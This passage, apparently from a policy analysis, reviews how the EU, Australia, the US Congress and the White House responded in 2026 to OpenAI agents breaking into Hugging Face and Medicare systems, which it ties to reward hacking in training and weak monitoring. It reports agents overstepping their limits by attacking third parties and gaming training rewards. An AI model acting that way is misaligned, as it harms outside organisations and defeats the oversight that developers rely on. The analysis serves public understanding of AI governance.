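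Timing is also a problem, because the Act's duties mostly concern models that a company offers in Europe, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and is now on sale, which gives the AI Office a stronger argument. If the AI Office loses, that will show that the law covers agents less well while companies are still testing them, and all the incidents at the four developers either happened in tests or other internal work or came to light through the companies themselves.

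### Australia and the proposals in Congress

In Australia the Medicare breach mattered more than the one at Hugging Face, because the victim was the government. The news site Information Age (2026) reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister thought the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised for its handling of the matter and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. By November the government was planning tougher controls on AI. The anger seems to have been about the break-in and the delay in reporting it, and a rule could address both without mentioning training.

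By 4 December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer (2026), an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement resembles the 1938 rule on new drugs, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

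The SAFE AI Act fits the summer's events best. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face would then have a claim without proving that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack it. Liability would also give developers a reason to examine the rewards they use in training, though the proposal doesn't specify which ones to use. The government could require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which would directly restrict training. But the proposal is only a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

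It is hard to say how much of this the incidents caused. The FRONTIER Act revises an earlier proposal, but the liability rule in the SAFE AI Act looks like a reaction to agents that hack other companies. The sponsors would have found the rule harder to explain a year earlier.

### Which causes governments took up

| Measure | Status | Main concerns | Connection with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 | Binding, but earlier than the incident | Safety plans and reporting | None directly |
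| State attorneys general | Enforcement of existing law | The break-in itself | Possible access to records |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Monitoring and auditing | Asks for monitoring during training |
| Super Intelligence Force | Demand with no clear legal duty | Late reporting | None |
| Federal guidance | Voluntary | Containment, monitoring and response | Covers incidents in training, but not rewards |
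| EU AI Office | Enforcement of existing law | Security, evaluation and monitoring | None that officials have named |
| Australia's plans | Proposed | The breach and its late disclosure | Unclear |
| Three proposals in Congress | Proposed | Dangerous releases and harm to others | One would allow limits on capability growth |

Governments mostly addressed the failures around the model: weak isolation, poor monitoring and slow reporting. This was a reasonable place to start because the evidence that safeguards would have helped is stronger than the evidence about rewards, and security agencies already knew how to write guidance on containment. It is also easier for outsiders to check whether a company runs a monitor than to judge millions of rewards.

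Even analysts who identified the training fault tended to move on to security. cep's *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* mentions reward hacking in its full title, but the lessons it draws are about cyber defence and Europe's dependence on foreign models. In Kingdon's terms, security experts had solutions ready, and nobody had a tested solution for faulty training rewards.

A modest rule could require developers to inspect a sample of the attempts they reward, as China requires them to do with training data. No government has proposed this. If agents had cheated in 0.5% of the rewarded attempts, a sample of 4,000 would be expected to contain 20 cases. Recognising the cheating would be difficult. OpenAI reviewed millions of attempts after the break-in, but by then it knew what to look for and had improved its monitor accordingly. It also says that a clever shortcut is sometimes what a developer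 wants.

### A fast response or a weak one

Governments arguably responded very well, given that the incident killed nobody. Within three months, the president had signed an accord with the leading developers, federal agencies had defined a new kind of incident, and European regulators had opened an investigation. By contrast, after Uber's test car killed someone, federal regulators took three years to order companies to report crashes. The administration had come to office promising to remove restrictions, but it was now telling companies to disclose their failures.

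Basu instead sees the same events as a government making self-regulation its official policy. The new American measures are promises, advice and a demand with doubtful legal force. The binding rules came earlier or don't clearly apply, and the companies can reverse the changes they made to their own safeguards. Self-regulation also relies on companies to notice and report problems, and this step went wrong in May and June, when OpenAI failed to act on warnings from its own staff.

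The critics are right about the law as it stood in early December, but it is too soon to say that the incident will not lead to new law. Congress passed the 1938 drug act about eight and a half months after the first reports of deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide. The same interval after OpenAI's disclosure would end in early April 2027. But the drug bill's supporters had an advantage because the Senate had already passed a version. None of the three AI proposals has got that far, and the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.
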